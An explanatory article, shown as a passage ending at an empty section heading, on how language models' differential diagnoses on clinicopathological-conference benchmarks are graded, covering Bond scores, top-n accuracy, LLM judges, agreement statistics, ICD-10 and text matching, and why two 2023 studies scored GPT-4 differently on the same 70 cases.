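# Automated grading of medical diagnosis benchmarks and the reproducibility of their results

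## How is a language model's diagnosis marked right or wrong?

Diagnostic benchmarks measure how often a computer program can work out what is wrong with a patient from a written description. The program reads a case and returns a differential diagnosis (or differential), which is a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the patient's findings. A grader compares that list with the reference diagnosis, which is the final diagnosis on record for the case (many papers call it the ground truth). The program's diagnostic accuracy is the share of cases that pass this comparison.

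A differential diagnosis is free text, so it can't be graded by matching letters to a key, as a multiple-choice exam can. If the recorded diagnosis is "encephalitis due to Behçet disease" and the model answers "neuro-Behçet disease", a grader has to decide whether the two phrases mean the same thing. Physicians used to do this grading, but now a second language model often does.

### The cases

The best-known test cases come from the clinicopathological conferences (CPCs) of Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. Physicians there began teaching from patient case studies in the late 1800s, according to Caruso's *An AI System With Detailed Diagnostic Reasoning Makes Its Case*, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published the conferences continuously since 1923. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) introduced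 CPC-Bench, a benchmark built from all 7,102 conferences published by February 2025.

At each conference, the patient's doctors first present the history, the examination and the early test results. An expert who had no part in the patient's care then reasons aloud through the possibilities, gives a differential and chooses the most likely diagnosis. Finally, the patient's doctors reveal the answer, which is usually based on pathology, such as a biopsy. The published article keeps this order, with a section for the case presentation and another for the expert's differential, followed by the later tests and final diagnosis. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) count about 1,080 words in a typical presentation.

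This layout suits software testing well because researchers can cut the article just before the expert speaks, give the first part to a program and keep the rest as the answer key. The cases are also hard and full of misleading findings. New ones keep appearing, which helps because a language model may have read the old ones during training. Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted proposed in 1959 that medical computing be judged on complex cases, and Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) still start from that proposal in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*.

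Researchers used the test on diagnostic programs long before they used it on language models. *Differential Diagnosis Generators* (Bond, Schwartz and colleagues, 2012) tested four commercial programs on 20 cases, some from the journal and some from a self-assessment course for physicians. *Evaluation of medical decision support systems (DDX generators) using real medical cases* (Fritz, Kleinhans and colleagues, 2022) tested two such programs on 50 of the journal's cases. One recognized the target diagnosis in 56% of the cases and the other in 68%.

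CPC cases are a poor sample of ordinary medicine. Editors have condensed each one into a puzzle with enough clues to solve it, and they favor rare diseases and unusual presentations of common ones. A high score on these cases doesn't mean a program would do well with a patient who has just walked in.

### From case text to accuracy figure

*Case 36-2021* (2021) concerns a 22-year-old man with a painful, reddened left hand. The reference diagnosis is infection with *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*, a bacterium that people usually catch from fish or livestock. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, the preprint of the study that *Science* later published, gave the case to o1-preview, a model that OpenAI had released that September. The prompt asked for a differential in order of probability. The model returned seven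 entries:

1. Cutaneous anthrax
2. Ulceroglandular tularemia
3. Erysipeloid infection (*Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae*)
4. Necrotizing soft tissue infection
5. Staphylococcal skin and soft tissue infection
6. Cat-scratch disease
7. Tick-borne relapsing fever

The third entry matches the reference diagnosis. Whether the answer counts as correct depends on how far down the list the measure reaches. Top-n accuracy is the share of cases in which the reference diagnosis is among the first n entries:

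top-n accuracy = (cases with the reference diagnosis at rank n or better) ÷ (all cases)

The model put anthrax first, so it got this case wrong under top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first entry, but right under top-3 or top-10 accuracy. Over all 143 cases in the study, o1-preview named the correct diagnosis first in 52% and somewhere on the same list in 78.3%.

Top-10 accuracy can never be lower than top-1 accuracy, and it is often much higher. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025) tested AMIE, a Google model for diagnosis, on 302 CPC cases. AMIE ranked the reference diagnosis first in 89 cases (29%) and in the top ten in 177 (59%).

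A longer list also has more chances to include the correct diagnosis. AMIE gave ten diagnoses per case, while the physicians in the same study gave a median of six. To see whether this favored the model, McDuff and colleagues cut each of its lists to the length of the physician's list for that case. The model's accuracy stayed at about 59%, so the extra entries had added almost nothing. They could matter more in other studies, so a figure for "diagnosis anywhere on the list" means little without the length of the lists.

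Grading also requires a reference diagnosis to compare with the model's. For CPC-Bench, Buckley and colleagues extracted it automatically from the last section of each article that contains the word "diagnosis". Ordinary hospital records have no such section, so for the emergency-room cases in their study, Brodeur and colleagues had two physicians read each patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, independently write a final diagnosis, and then reconcile their differences.

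### The Bond score

A yes-or-no verdict does not distinguish near misses from answers that are far off. GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, was also tested on the case of the painful hand. It listed nine possible diagnoses, mostly bacterial skin infections, and none was correct, but the list was closer than a list of cancers would have been. The Bond score, named after the first author of the 2012 comparison, measures how close a list came. *Accuracy of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model in a Complex Diagnostic Challenge* (Kanjee, Crowe and Rodman, 2023) includes one GPT-4 list for each step of the scale. The table shows the first entry of each list, although the score applies to the whole list.

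| Bond score | Meaning | Reference diagnosis | First entry on GPT-4's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The list includes the actual diagnosis | Encephalitis due to Behçet disease | Neuro-Behçet disease |
| 4 | Something very close, but not exact | Regional myocarditis due to *Listeria* infection | Lyme carditis |
| 3 | Something closely related that might have helped | *Erysipelothrix rhusiopathiae* infection | Streptococcal cellulitis |
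| 2 | Something related, but unlikely to help | Cerebral amyloid angiopathy–related inflammation | Autoimmune encephalitis |
| 0 | Nothing close | Anti-MDA5 dermatomyositis | Coccidioidomycosis (valley fever) |

The score does not depend on where the correct diagnosis ranks in the model's answer. In the case of the painful hand, o1-preview scored 5 with the correct diagnosis in third place, and it would have scored the same with it in seventh.

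This version has no score of 1, and a complete miss gets 0. McDuff and colleagues used a version that runs from 1 to 5, so a complete miss gets 1. This difference changes averages. If half of a program's lists score 5 and the other half miss completely, the mean is 2.5 on one version and 3.0 on the other. The original 2012 paper is unclear about whether its scale included 0. Its abstract describes scores of "one through five", but the 95% confidence interval for the weakest program runs from 0.71 to 2.69 around a mean of 1.70. Twenty scores between 1 and 5 can't produce an interval that wide, so the scale probably did include 0.

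Researchers often turn Bond scores back into a percentage by choosing which scores count as correct. Counting only 5s gives the share of lists that contain the diagnosis. Brodeur and colleagues counted both 4s and 5s for their emergency-room cases. GPT-4's list for the *Listeria* case, led by Lyme carditis, is a success under that rule but a failure if only 5s count.

### Who does the grading

Traditionally, a panel of physicians marks the answers in a study. Two physicians usually grade independently, then settle disagreements by discussion or bring in a third. Kanjee and colleagues did this using the Bond score. Other panels give each diagnosis a yes or no, as in *ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis Lists for Complex Case–Derived Clinical Vignettes*.

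An automated grader is a program that replaces the panel. The simplest kind compares the text of the two diagnoses, or translates both into codes from a standard catalogue of diseases and checks whether the codes agree. It costs little to run and always gives the same result. But it doesn't take meaning into account, so it could confuse diseases with similar names. In the case of the painful hand, the correct answer was "erysipeloid", and GPT-4's unsuccessful list included "erysipelas", a different infection whose name starts with the same eight letters.

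An LLM judge is an automated grader that is itself a language model. McDuff and colleagues split each differential into its entries and used Med-PaLM 2, a Google model with medical training, to grade each one. They gave it the predicted and true diagnoses and asked whether the prediction was correct, "y" or "n". A list counted as correct for top-n accuracy if any of its first n entries got a "y". Other judges read the whole list at once and return a Bond score or the rank of the matching entry. The matching rule, which defines what counts as a match, may be a detailed rubric or just the word "correct" in the question.

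Researchers automate grading mostly because there are so many diagnoses to mark. The study of AMIE collected five differentials for each of 302 cases, some from the model and some from physicians with and without help. Nineteen specialist physicians marked the resulting 1,510 lists, which had up to ten entries each. In the emergency-room study, two physicians graded 945 lists. In one CPC-Bench task, a model revises its differential at up to five points as each of 377 cases unfolds, which produces as many as 1,885 lists for every model tested. McDuff and colleagues call human evaluation "time and cost-prohibitive" for many experiments. Some experiments would hardly be possible without automated grading. For example, Buckley and colleagues used an LLM judge to grade thousands of responses so they could follow how GPT-5's accuracy changed as it received more of a case's text.

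### Measuring agreement between graders

Before trusting an automated grader, researchers usually run it on answers that physicians have already marked. Suppose that physicians and an LLM judge both grade the same 100 differentials, with these (invented) results:

| | Judge: correct | Judge: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physicians: correct** | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| **Physicians: incorrect** | 8 | 32 | 40 |
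| **Total** | 62 | 38 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of answers that get the same verdict from both graders. Here it is (54 + 32) / 100 = 86%.

Some of that agreement would arise by luck. The physicians marked 60% of the answers correct and the judge marked 62%. If the judge had handed out its marks at random in those proportions, both would still have said "correct" on 0.60 × 0.62 = 37.2% of answers and "incorrect" on 0.40 × 0.38 = 15.2%. Chance alone therefore gives 52.4% agreement. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the two graders covered:

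κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, κ = (0.86 − 0.524) ÷ (1 − 0.524) = 0.71. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The same 86% agreement can come with a much lower kappa. When two physicians scored o1-preview's plans for further tests on CPC cases, Brodeur and colleagues found that they agreed on 113 of 132 (86%), but κ was only 0.28. Nearly all the plans were good, and 87.5% got the top mark. When almost every answer deserves the same verdict, two graders will agree most of the time even if neither can tell good from bad, and kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is therefore hard to compare between studies, because it falls as the mix of answers becomes more lopsided, even if the graders are equally careful.

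On a scale with several steps, such as the Bond score, a weighted kappa gives partial credit for near agreement, so a 4 against a 5 is penalized less than a 0 against a 5. Percent agreement can also count near matches as agreement. In their 2026 comparison of LLM judges, Buckley and colleagues counted a judge as agreeing with physicians if its Bond score was within one point of theirs.

Grader sensitivity and specificity show which way a grader errs, which percent agreement and kappa do not. Researchers borrow both measures from medical testing and treat the physicians' verdicts as the truth. Sensitivity is the share of truly correct answers that the grader marks correct, here 54 ÷ 60 = 90%. Specificity is the share of truly incorrect answers that it marks incorrect, here 32 ÷ 40 = 80%. A lenient grader tends to have high sensitivity and low specificity, while a strict grader tends to have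 the reverse. Both measures can apply to single entries or to whole lists, but the results will differ because one mistaken "yes" among ten wrong entries is enough to pass the list.

Grading can also be checked for consistency. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, take their terms from draft guidance by the US Food and Drug Administration. Repeatability is "the closeness of agreement of repeated measurements taken under the same conditions", and reproducibility is the closeness of agreement when the conditions change in ways fixed beforehand. They apply these terms to models' answers, but the definitions also work for grading. If the same judge marks the same 100 lists twice, with the same instructions and settings, the agreement between the two runs shows its repeatability. If another judge or another team of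 physicians marks those lists, the agreement with the first judge shows reproducibility.

A language model used as a grader can answer "y" to a question one time and "n" the next, because it samples each word from a range of likely ones. A consistent grader can still be wrong. A program that compares diagnoses letter for letter always gives the same result, but it will reject a correct answer of "neuro-Behçet disease" every time if the reference diagnosis is worded differently.

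## Why did GPT-4 get different scores on the same 70 cases?

In 2023, two research teams tested GPT-4 on the same 70 CPC cases and got different scores. One team had physicians grade the answers, and the other used a language model. The change of grader may not account for the whole difference, because the studies may have differed in other ways too.

### The physicians' score

Kanjee and colleagues published their test in *JAMA* in June 2023, three months after OpenAI released GPT-4. They started with 80 conferences published in 2021 and 2022, then excluded four that were not diagnostic puzzles and six that were too long to run as a single chat, which left 70. They developed a prompt using seven newer cases that were not part of the test. In the prompt, they explained how the conferences are structured and asked for a differential ranked by probability. They then pasted each article into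 a fresh chat, stopping just before the discussant's first response.

Two of the physicians scored every list independently. They disagreed on about one in three lists, and the third physician settled those. GPT-4's first diagnosis was right in 27 cases (39%), and the reference diagnosis was somewhere on the list in 45 (64%). The lists had nine entries on average, and the reference diagnosis had a mean rank of 2.5 when it was listed. In the 18 cases where GPT-4 listed it but did not put it first, its average position was between fourth and fifth.

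The physicians acknowledged that their scoring was somewhat subjective. They also thought 64% probably underestimated what GPT-4 could do, because their protocol had kept important diagnostic information out of the prompt in some cases.

### The language model's score

Google's study of AMIE used 302 cases, including all 70 of these. McDuff and colleagues posted the study as a preprint in late 2023, and *Nature* published it in April 2025. They wanted to know whether AMIE was better than GPT-4, but they could not compare the physicians' scores directly because different physicians had graded the two models' lists. Instead, they used an automated grader to score both models on the 70 shared cases.

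Med-PaLM 2 graded the entries on each list one at a time. Its prompt contained only the question "Is our predicted diagnosis correct (y/n)?" and the two diagnoses to compare, without the patient's history. The prompt did not define "correct", so Med-PaLM 2 had no guidance on whether a broader category of disease was acceptable or whether an answer had to name the organ or microbe involved.

McDuff and colleagues give GPT-4's results only as a curve on a graph, with no values in the text. They acknowledge that their estimates differed from published ones for the same cases, but they don't say by how much or in which direction, so there is no exact second figure to compare with the physicians' 64%. They do report which model was ahead at each list length, which gives some idea of how GPT-4's score changed.

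### Which model was better?

The answer depends on whether one compares the published figures or the two models' results under the same grader.

| Comparison | GPT-4 | AMIE | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures, first diagnosis only | 39% (70 cases, physicians) | 29% (302 cases, LLM judge) | GPT-4 |
| Published figures, whole list | 64% (70 cases, physicians) | 59% (302 cases, LLM judge) | GPT-4 |
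| Same 70 cases and same LLM judge, first diagnosis only | Plotted only | Plotted only | GPT-4, marginally |
| Same 70 cases and same LLM judge, top 2 to top 10 | Plotted only | Plotted only | AMIE |

In the published figures, GPT-4 leads AMIE by ten points on the first diagnosis and by five on the whole list. When the same grader scores both models on the same cases, GPT-4's lead on the first diagnosis shrinks and is not statistically significant, and it trails AMIE on the whole list. AMIE's advantage is clearest from the third entry onward.

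The grader may not explain the whole reversal, because the set of cases changed too. AMIE's 59% covers 302 cases, and the 70 could have been easier for it than the rest. Suppose Med-PaLM 2 had passed 45 of GPT-4's lists, as the physicians did. AMIE would then have needed about 46 to be ahead. At its usual rate it would have got about 41, and five extra successes in 70 cases would not be unusual by chance. If AMIE did no better on these cases than on the others, however, GPT-4 must have scored below 59% when graded by Med-PaLM 2, at least five points less than the physicians gave it. The ranking alone doesn't show which happened, but the second explanation seems more likely because McDuff and colleagues report a discrepancy with the earlier results.

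They also repeated the comparison with GPT-4 and AMIE as graders, and all three graders gave similar trends. This is decent evidence that the ranking did not depend on using Med-PaLM 2, especially since there is no obvious reason why GPT-4 would favor AMIE's lists over its own. But the three graders were not fully independent, because Google built both Med-PaLM 2 and AMIE on PaLM 2. The check also supports the order of the two models more than any particular accuracy figure, because graders can show similar trends while giving different scores. One grader could pass half of GPT-4's lists and another two-thirds, and both could still put AMIE ahead.

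### How specific must a diagnosis be?

McDuff and colleagues argue that the rubric for deciding whether a list includes the diagnosis is clear, but that people can still disagree about whether an individual diagnosis is "specific enough" to count. They consider this the likely reason their results differed from the physicians', but they did not test it.

One of the 70 cases shows how the same answer can be graded differently. The reference diagnosis is Langerhans-cell histiocytosis of the lung and liver, a rare disease in which certain immune cells build up in the organs. GPT-4 missed it completely. When Brodeur and colleagues later gave the case to o1-preview, the first entry on its list was "Pulmonary Langerhans Cell Histiocytosis", and physicians gave the list the full Bond score of 5. The entry has the right disease but only one of the two organs. Above the list, o1-preview also mentioned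 involvement outside the lungs, which a physician reading the whole answer would see. A grader that received only the entry and the reference diagnosis could reasonably answer either "y" or "n".

The physicians' own scores for GPT-4 show how much such decisions can matter. The 64% counts only Bond scores of 5 as correct. When Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview with GPT-4 on the 70 cases, they also counted scores of 4, which raised GPT-4's result to 72.9%, or 51 cases. The answers and the physicians' scores hadn't changed, so lowering the threshold alone added six cases, or almost nine percentage points.

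This result reflects a looser matching rule than the one Med-PaLM 2 probably applied. It is unknown how many of the 45 successful lists would have failed under a stricter rule. Still, the exercise makes the explanation credible, because a handful of borderline answers is enough to produce a gap of this size on a set of 70 cases.

### Was the language model a strict grader?

If Med-PaLM 2 was stricter than physicians, it should also have been stricter with AMIE's lists. The AMIE study lets us check this because specialist physicians graded the same 302 lists and gave 54% of them the top quality score (a Bond score of 5). The top-10 accuracy was 59.1%.

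The 59.1% is Med-PaLM 2's figure and the 54% is the specialists', so the LLM judge was more lenient on these lists. The study's abstract is confusing on this point because it introduces the results for assisted physicians as quality scores, which came from the specialists, but then gives top-10 accuracies. In the main text, however, McDuff and colleagues define top-n accuracy by the entries that the language model marked correct.

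The same comparison is possible for some of the lists that physicians wrote in the study:

| Author of the list | Median entries | Specialists: top quality score | LLM judge: diagnosis in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE | 10 | 54% | 59.1% |
| Physicians with AMIE's help | 8 | 49% | 51.8% |
| Physicians without help | 6 | 33% (average of two groups) | 33.6% |

The LLM judge's figure is higher by about five points for AMIE, three for physicians with its help and less than one for physicians alone. Three rows are limited evidence, but longer lists would produce this pattern if Med-PaLM 2 sometimes output "y" by mistake, since each extra entry adds a chance that an error will cause the whole list to be marked correct.

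Similar totals can also hide disagreements, because a list that the judge wrongly passes cancels out one that it wrongly fails. Med-PaLM 2 and the human raters agreed on individual entries at κ = 0.631, which is well above chance but still allows a fair number of different verdicts. McDuff and colleagues' conclusion that the automated metric "faithfully captures" whether a list contains the diagnosis seems a little generous, given the five-point difference on their own model.

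If Med-PaLM 2 was more lenient than Google's specialists but stricter than the physicians in the *JAMA* study, then the two groups of physicians probably had different standards. Their grading procedures certainly differed. In the *JAMA* study, two physicians scored each list and a third resolved disputes. In Google's study, one specialist in the relevant field read the full case report, wrote their own differential and then graded five lists alone. Alternatively, Med-PaLM 2 may have been lenient with how AMIE phrased its diagnoses and strict with how GPT-4 phrased its own.

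Later evidence fits the idea that the *JAMA* physicians graded somewhat generously. Buckley and colleagues collected physicians' scores for CPC answers from several studies, including the *JAMA* study, and had three leading language models grade the same answers. The physicians' mean was 88% of the maximum score, while the models' means ranged from 71% to 80%.

### What else differed between the studies?

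Everything so far assumes that both graders saw the same answers from GPT-4, which isn't certain. McDuff and colleagues refer to the differentials that GPT-4 produced and cite the *JAMA* study, which suggests they graded the original lists. But the *JAMA* article prints only five of the 70 lists, so they would have had to get the others from the *JAMA* researchers. They don't mention doing that or running GPT-4 again. Their graph shows averages over ten trials, but they don't specify whether a trial was a new set of answers or another round of grading.

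If both graders scored the same GPT-4 lists, then the case text, the prompt and the version of GPT-4 were also the same, and the gap comes entirely from grading. "Grading" here includes the steps around the judge, such as splitting the lists. Some entries named a general condition followed by several examples in parentheses, such as autoimmune encephalitis with three possible antibodies, and a judge has to decide whether that counts as naming any one of them.

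If they generated new answers, the other differences could have contributed:

- **Case text.** The *JAMA* team pasted in everything before the discussant spoke. For AMIE, Google's team extracted the patient history by hand, with a median of 1,031 words, and left out images and tables. That is close to the length of a typical case presentation, so the two texts were probably much the same. What GPT-4 would have received in a second run is not on record.
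- **Prompt.** GPT-4's original prompt asked for a ranking by probability. AMIE's asked for a "diverse and thorough" differential with at least ten possibilities. A request for variety could help a model catch the diagnosis somewhere on the list without helping it choose the best first answer, and AMIE's results have that shape. Part of its lead over GPT-4 may therefore be due to the prompt. The prompt could explain the change in GPT-4's own score only if GPT-4 also got a new one.
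- **List length.** GPT-4's lists averaged nine entries and AMIE's had ten. This probably made little difference, since AMIE was about as accurate with nine entries as with ten. Its lead was also already clear at the third entry, long before GPT-4's lists ran out.
- **Version of GPT-4.** Neither team names the version it tested, and OpenAI released more than one under that name in 2023. Most of the training data for the version in the *JAMA* study ended in September 2021. A later version might have read the published solutions to more of the cases, which would tend to raise its score.
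- **Chance.** GPT-4 can give different answers to the same prompt, and each case is worth 1.4 percentage points. A new run could gain or lose a few points with no change in the model or the grader.

The matching rule is the only one of these differences with a measured effect on GPT-4's score, almost nine points, and McDuff and colleagues themselves point to it. The grader is therefore the best-supported explanation for the gap, and the only one if they reused the original lists. Its share of the gap can't be quantified because the size of the gap is unpublished and the origin of the second set of answers is unclear.

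Buckley and colleagues have since re-scored GPT-4's original answers with a judge trained to imitate physicians' grading, and this reproduced the high accuracy of the *JAMA* study. A simple test is still missing, which is to have an LLM judge grade those same answers using Med-PaLM 2's one-line question and count the verdicts that change. This would show how much of a gap the question itself can create.

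## What makes an automated grader's verdict differ from a physician's?

Physicians and automated graders can reach different verdicts because they work from different information and apply different matching rules. A physician who has read the whole case knows what the patient had, which test confirmed it and how the doctors treated it. An automated grader may have only two codes or two short phrases to compare.

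One of the GPT-4 lists that Kanjee and colleagues published shows how much the grading method matters. The reference diagnosis is regional myocarditis (inflammation of part of the heart muscle) due to infection with the bacterium *Listeria monocytogenes*. GPT-4 put Lyme carditis, a heart infection by a different bacterium, first. Six more of its ten entries were forms of myocarditis: giant-cell, viral, autoimmune, drug-induced, and the kinds caused by parvovirus B19 and toxoplasmosis. The other three were bacterial endocarditis, sarcoidosis and Chagas disease. The list has the right organ and kind of illness but doesn't include *Listeria*. The physicians gave it a Bond score of 4.

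### Comparing disease codes

Graders that compare codes mostly use the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10), which arranges diseases in a tree. Each category has a code made of a letter and two digits, such as A32 for listeriosis. Related categories form sections, and sections form chapters, such as chapter I for infectious diseases (A00 to B99).

Chiu, Ko and colleagues (2024) applied this method to 104 CPC cases in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard for five diagnoses per case and counted a list as correct if any diagnosis fell in the same category as the reference diagnosis. GPT-4 scored 31.7% (30.7% in the paper's table). The same answers scored 71.2% when a diagnosis only had to be in the same chapter as the reference.

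Neither category-level nor chapter-level matching of diagnosis codes corresponds well to a physician's idea of a match. In one case, the reference diagnosis was a high-grade B-cell lymphoma, which Chiu and colleagues coded as C83.30. Bard and Claude 2 both listed C85.9, a lymphoma of unspecified type, and failed at category level because C85 is a different category from C83, though a physician might well have called that answer very close. At chapter level, GPT-4 got credit for the same case with C79.9, a cancer that has spread from elsewhere in the body, because all cancers share a chapter.

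For the *Listeria* list, the verdict depends on how the coder files the reference diagnosis. (The codes and verdicts here are the author's own.) If the coder files it under listeriosis (A32), the list fails at category level because no entry shares that category, but passes at chapter level because Lyme disease (A69.2) is in the same chapter. A coder could also file the case as infective myocarditis (I40.0). The list would then pass at category level too, because it includes giant-cell myocarditis (I40.1). That match makes little medical sense, since giant-cell myocarditis is an autoimmune disease that doctors treat by suppressing the immune system, which is dangerous in someone with a bacterial infection.

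Converting free text into codes introduces its own errors. In *H-DDx*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a search model to find the 15 ICD-10 names closest to each diagnosis and had GPT-4o choose one. Of 101 diagnoses that clinicians had coded by hand, this method got 93.1% right, compared with 71.3% for the search model alone. Most of the wrong codes were still in the right part of the ICD-10 tree, such as alcoholic hepatitis for alcoholic steatohepatitis, and Lim and colleagues consider the errors harmless for that reason. But "transient fatigue" became heat fatigue, which is in another chapter, and drug-induced acute kidney injury ended up in the wrong category.

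One scoring method gives partial credit by expanding each diagnosis code to include all the levels above it, then measuring how much the two sets overlap. Listeriosis and Lyme disease each expand to a category, a section and the infectious-disease chapter. They share only the chapter, one item of three, so a comparison of these two diagnoses alone would score 0.33.

The full method compares a model's whole list with a whole reference differential, so a list that omits the right diagnosis can outscore one that includes it. In one case of bronchiectasis (permanently widened airways), GPT-4o listed the disease and scored 0.21, while MediPhi, a small medical model, left it out and scored 0.57 because its other entries were closer to the reference list. The score is a reasonable measure of how sensible a list looks overall, but it isn't a substitute for top-n accuracy.

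### Comparing text

A grader can also compare the wording directly, but if it counts shared words, it can score a correct synonym below a wrong answer. In the *Listeria* case, "cardiac listeriosis" would be a fair answer, yet it shares no words with the reference diagnosis, "regional myocarditis due to infection with *Listeria monocytogenes*", while the wrong answer "toxoplasmosis myocarditis" shares one.

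Embedding models reduce this problem. They turn each phrase into a long list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the grader accepts any pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold. *Thinking Like a Clinician* (2026) scores diagnoses this way. The choice of threshold can change the result a great deal. *RealICU* (2026), a benchmark for intensive care, includes a test on 100 pairs of phrases that a specialist had labeled, half of them matches. These were phrases for clinical actions, not diagnoses, but the mechanism is the same:

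| Similarity threshold | True matches found | Accepted pairs that were true matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 64% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 32% | 100% |

A threshold of 0.5 worked very well there, but a researcher who picked 0.7 without checking would have rejected two-thirds of the correct answers. Diagnoses are probably harder to grade, because two different diseases can have nearly the same name and appear in the same kinds of sentences. *Mind the Rarities* (2026), a benchmark of rare skin diseases, reports that BERTScore, a common similarity measure, tended to be high for all models and often gave higher scores to fluent answers that were clinically wrong.

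### Asking a language model

An LLM judge can recognize synonyms without a threshold, but someone still has to write its prompt. Lim and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same one-line question that Google's team had asked Med-PaLM 2 about each entry. They also criticize such judges because the matching criteria are implicit and can vary with the model and the prompt.

Defining "correct" helps only if the definition covers the difficult answers. The judge prompt in *Beyond English benchmarks* (2026), a study of models in Brazilian Portuguese, defines a correct diagnosis as "identical or clinically equivalent" and an incorrect one as "wrong or unrelated". Lyme carditis is incorrect under this rule. But if a model had answered just "myocarditis" in the *Listeria* case, the answer would be neither equivalent to the reference diagnosis nor wrong or unrelated, and the judge would have to choose without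 guidance. *DDX-TRACE* (2026) avoids this two-way choice by having its judge label each diagnosis exact, acceptable or unmatched, using a rubric written for the case. The prompt also instructs the judge not to accept a diagnosis just because it is clinically plausible.

In other studies, the judge model grades the whole list at once. Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating ChatGPT-4’s Accuracy in Identifying Final Diagnoses Within Differential Diagnoses*, gave GPT-4 a final diagnosis and a ten-entry list, then asked whether the list included the diagnosis and at what position. They did this for 1,176 lists from 392 published case reports. GPT-4.1, the judge in CPC-Bench, also checks a complete list for the presence and rank of the diagnosis. With this method, the judge makes one decision per list instead of ten and can compare the entries before choosing the best match.

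Hirosawa and colleagues acknowledge that their judge never saw the case descriptions. This can matter even when the two diagnoses look easy to compare. For example, the reference might be endocarditis due to *Staphylococcus aureus* and the model's answer "bacterial endocarditis". The missing organism matters little if the case text already reported a blood culture with *S. aureus*, but it matters a great deal if identifying the organism was the whole diagnostic problem. A judge that sees only the two diagnoses can't determine which is true.

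### Using a rubric and the full case file

Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) gives its judge much more information. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark, which turns 304 CPC cases into interactive exercises. A program starts with a short summary of the patient, asks questions, orders tests and commits to a single diagnosis. The judge, OpenAI's o3 model, has the full case file and a rubric written by physicians. It compares the program's answer with the reference diagnosis on the core disease, cause, site, specificity and completeness, then gives a score from 1 to 5.

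| SDBench score | What the answer gets right or wrong | Effect on care, where the rubric states one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Same as the reference, or more specific, with no unrelated or incorrect additions | |
| 4 | Right core disease, but a secondary detail or component is missing or slightly off | Management largely unchanged |
| 3 | Right general category, but a major error in cause, site or specificity, or an unrelated diagnosis added to a correct one | Changes the work-up or prognosis |
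| 2 | Only superficial similarity, such as a different disease in the same category | Fundamentally misdirects the work-up |
| 1 | No meaningful overlap | Likely to lead to harmful care |

Scores of 4 and 5 count as correct. Nori and colleagues chose this cut-off because a patient's treatment should stay largely the same at those scores.

Lyme carditis would probably score 3 in the *Listeria* case. It is a bacterial infection of the heart, but the cause is wrong, and the error affects treatment because doctors often treat severe Lyme carditis with ceftriaxone, which does not work against *Listeria*. A 2 is also arguable, since Lyme carditis is a different disease in the same category, but the answer fails with either score.

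A 4 therefore means different things on this rubric and on the Bond scale. The physicians gave GPT-4's list a Bond score of 4 because it came very close to the reference diagnosis, a standard that doesn't require the treatment to be right. Brodeur and colleagues and the Microsoft team both counted scores of 4 or more as correct, but the *Listeria* answer would pass on the Bond scale and fail on this rubric. The Bond score also covers the whole list of diagnoses, while SDBench grades only one.

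### Giving credit for related diagnoses

*Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* (Dinc, Bardak and colleagues, 2025) used a much looser rule to grade 22 models on 60 common cases and 104 complex ones. Its LLM judge gave a point for an exact match or for a related diagnosis with the same pathophysiology (underlying disease process) and disease category. By this standard, the best model's differential included the diagnosis in 92.2% of the complex cases once all test results were available. Lyme carditis would probably earn the point in the *Listeria* case, because both conditions are bacterial infections that inflame the heart muscle. The 92.2% is therefore not comparable with a figure that counts only Bond scores of 5.

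*Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* (Gaber, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) used 2,000 emergency-department cases. Its judge accepted a prediction if it meant the same as one of the patient's real diagnoses or "fell under a broader category" related to one. "Infectious myocarditis" would clearly pass in the *Listeria* case. Lyme carditis is less clear. It belongs to the same broader category as *Listeria* myocarditis, so a lenient judge could accept it under this rule, but it isn't a broader term for *Listeria* myocarditis.

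The clinicians who checked this judge used a different scale. They rated predictions as exact, clinically equivalent, clinically related or incorrect, and Gaber and colleagues counted the first two ratings as true and the last two as false. Under its instructions, the judge could therefore mark a prediction in the right broad category as true while the clinicians rated it "clinically related", which counted as false. Some of their disagreements may have come from this mismatch rather than from mistakes by the judge.

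The table shows the verdicts on GPT-4's *Listeria* list. Only the Bond score is published. Two verdicts follow directly from it, and the author made the others.

| Matching rule | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bond score, only 5s count | Incorrect | Physicians gave it a 4 |
| Bond score, 4s and 5s count | Correct | Physicians gave it a 4 |
| Identical or clinically equivalent | Incorrect | No entry means *Listeria* myocarditis |
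| Same pathophysiology and disease category | Probably correct | Lyme carditis is also a bacterial heart infection |
| Match or broader category | Unclear | Depends on how the judge reads "broader category" |
| ICD-10 category, reference filed as listeriosis | Incorrect | No entry is in A32 |
| ICD-10 category, reference filed as infective myocarditis | Correct | Giant-cell myocarditis is also in I40 |
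| ICD-10 chapter | Correct | Lyme disease is in the chapter of infectious diseases, and giant-cell myocarditis is in the heart chapter |
| SDBench rubric, first entry only | Incorrect | Lyme carditis would need different treatment |

### Answers that are partly right

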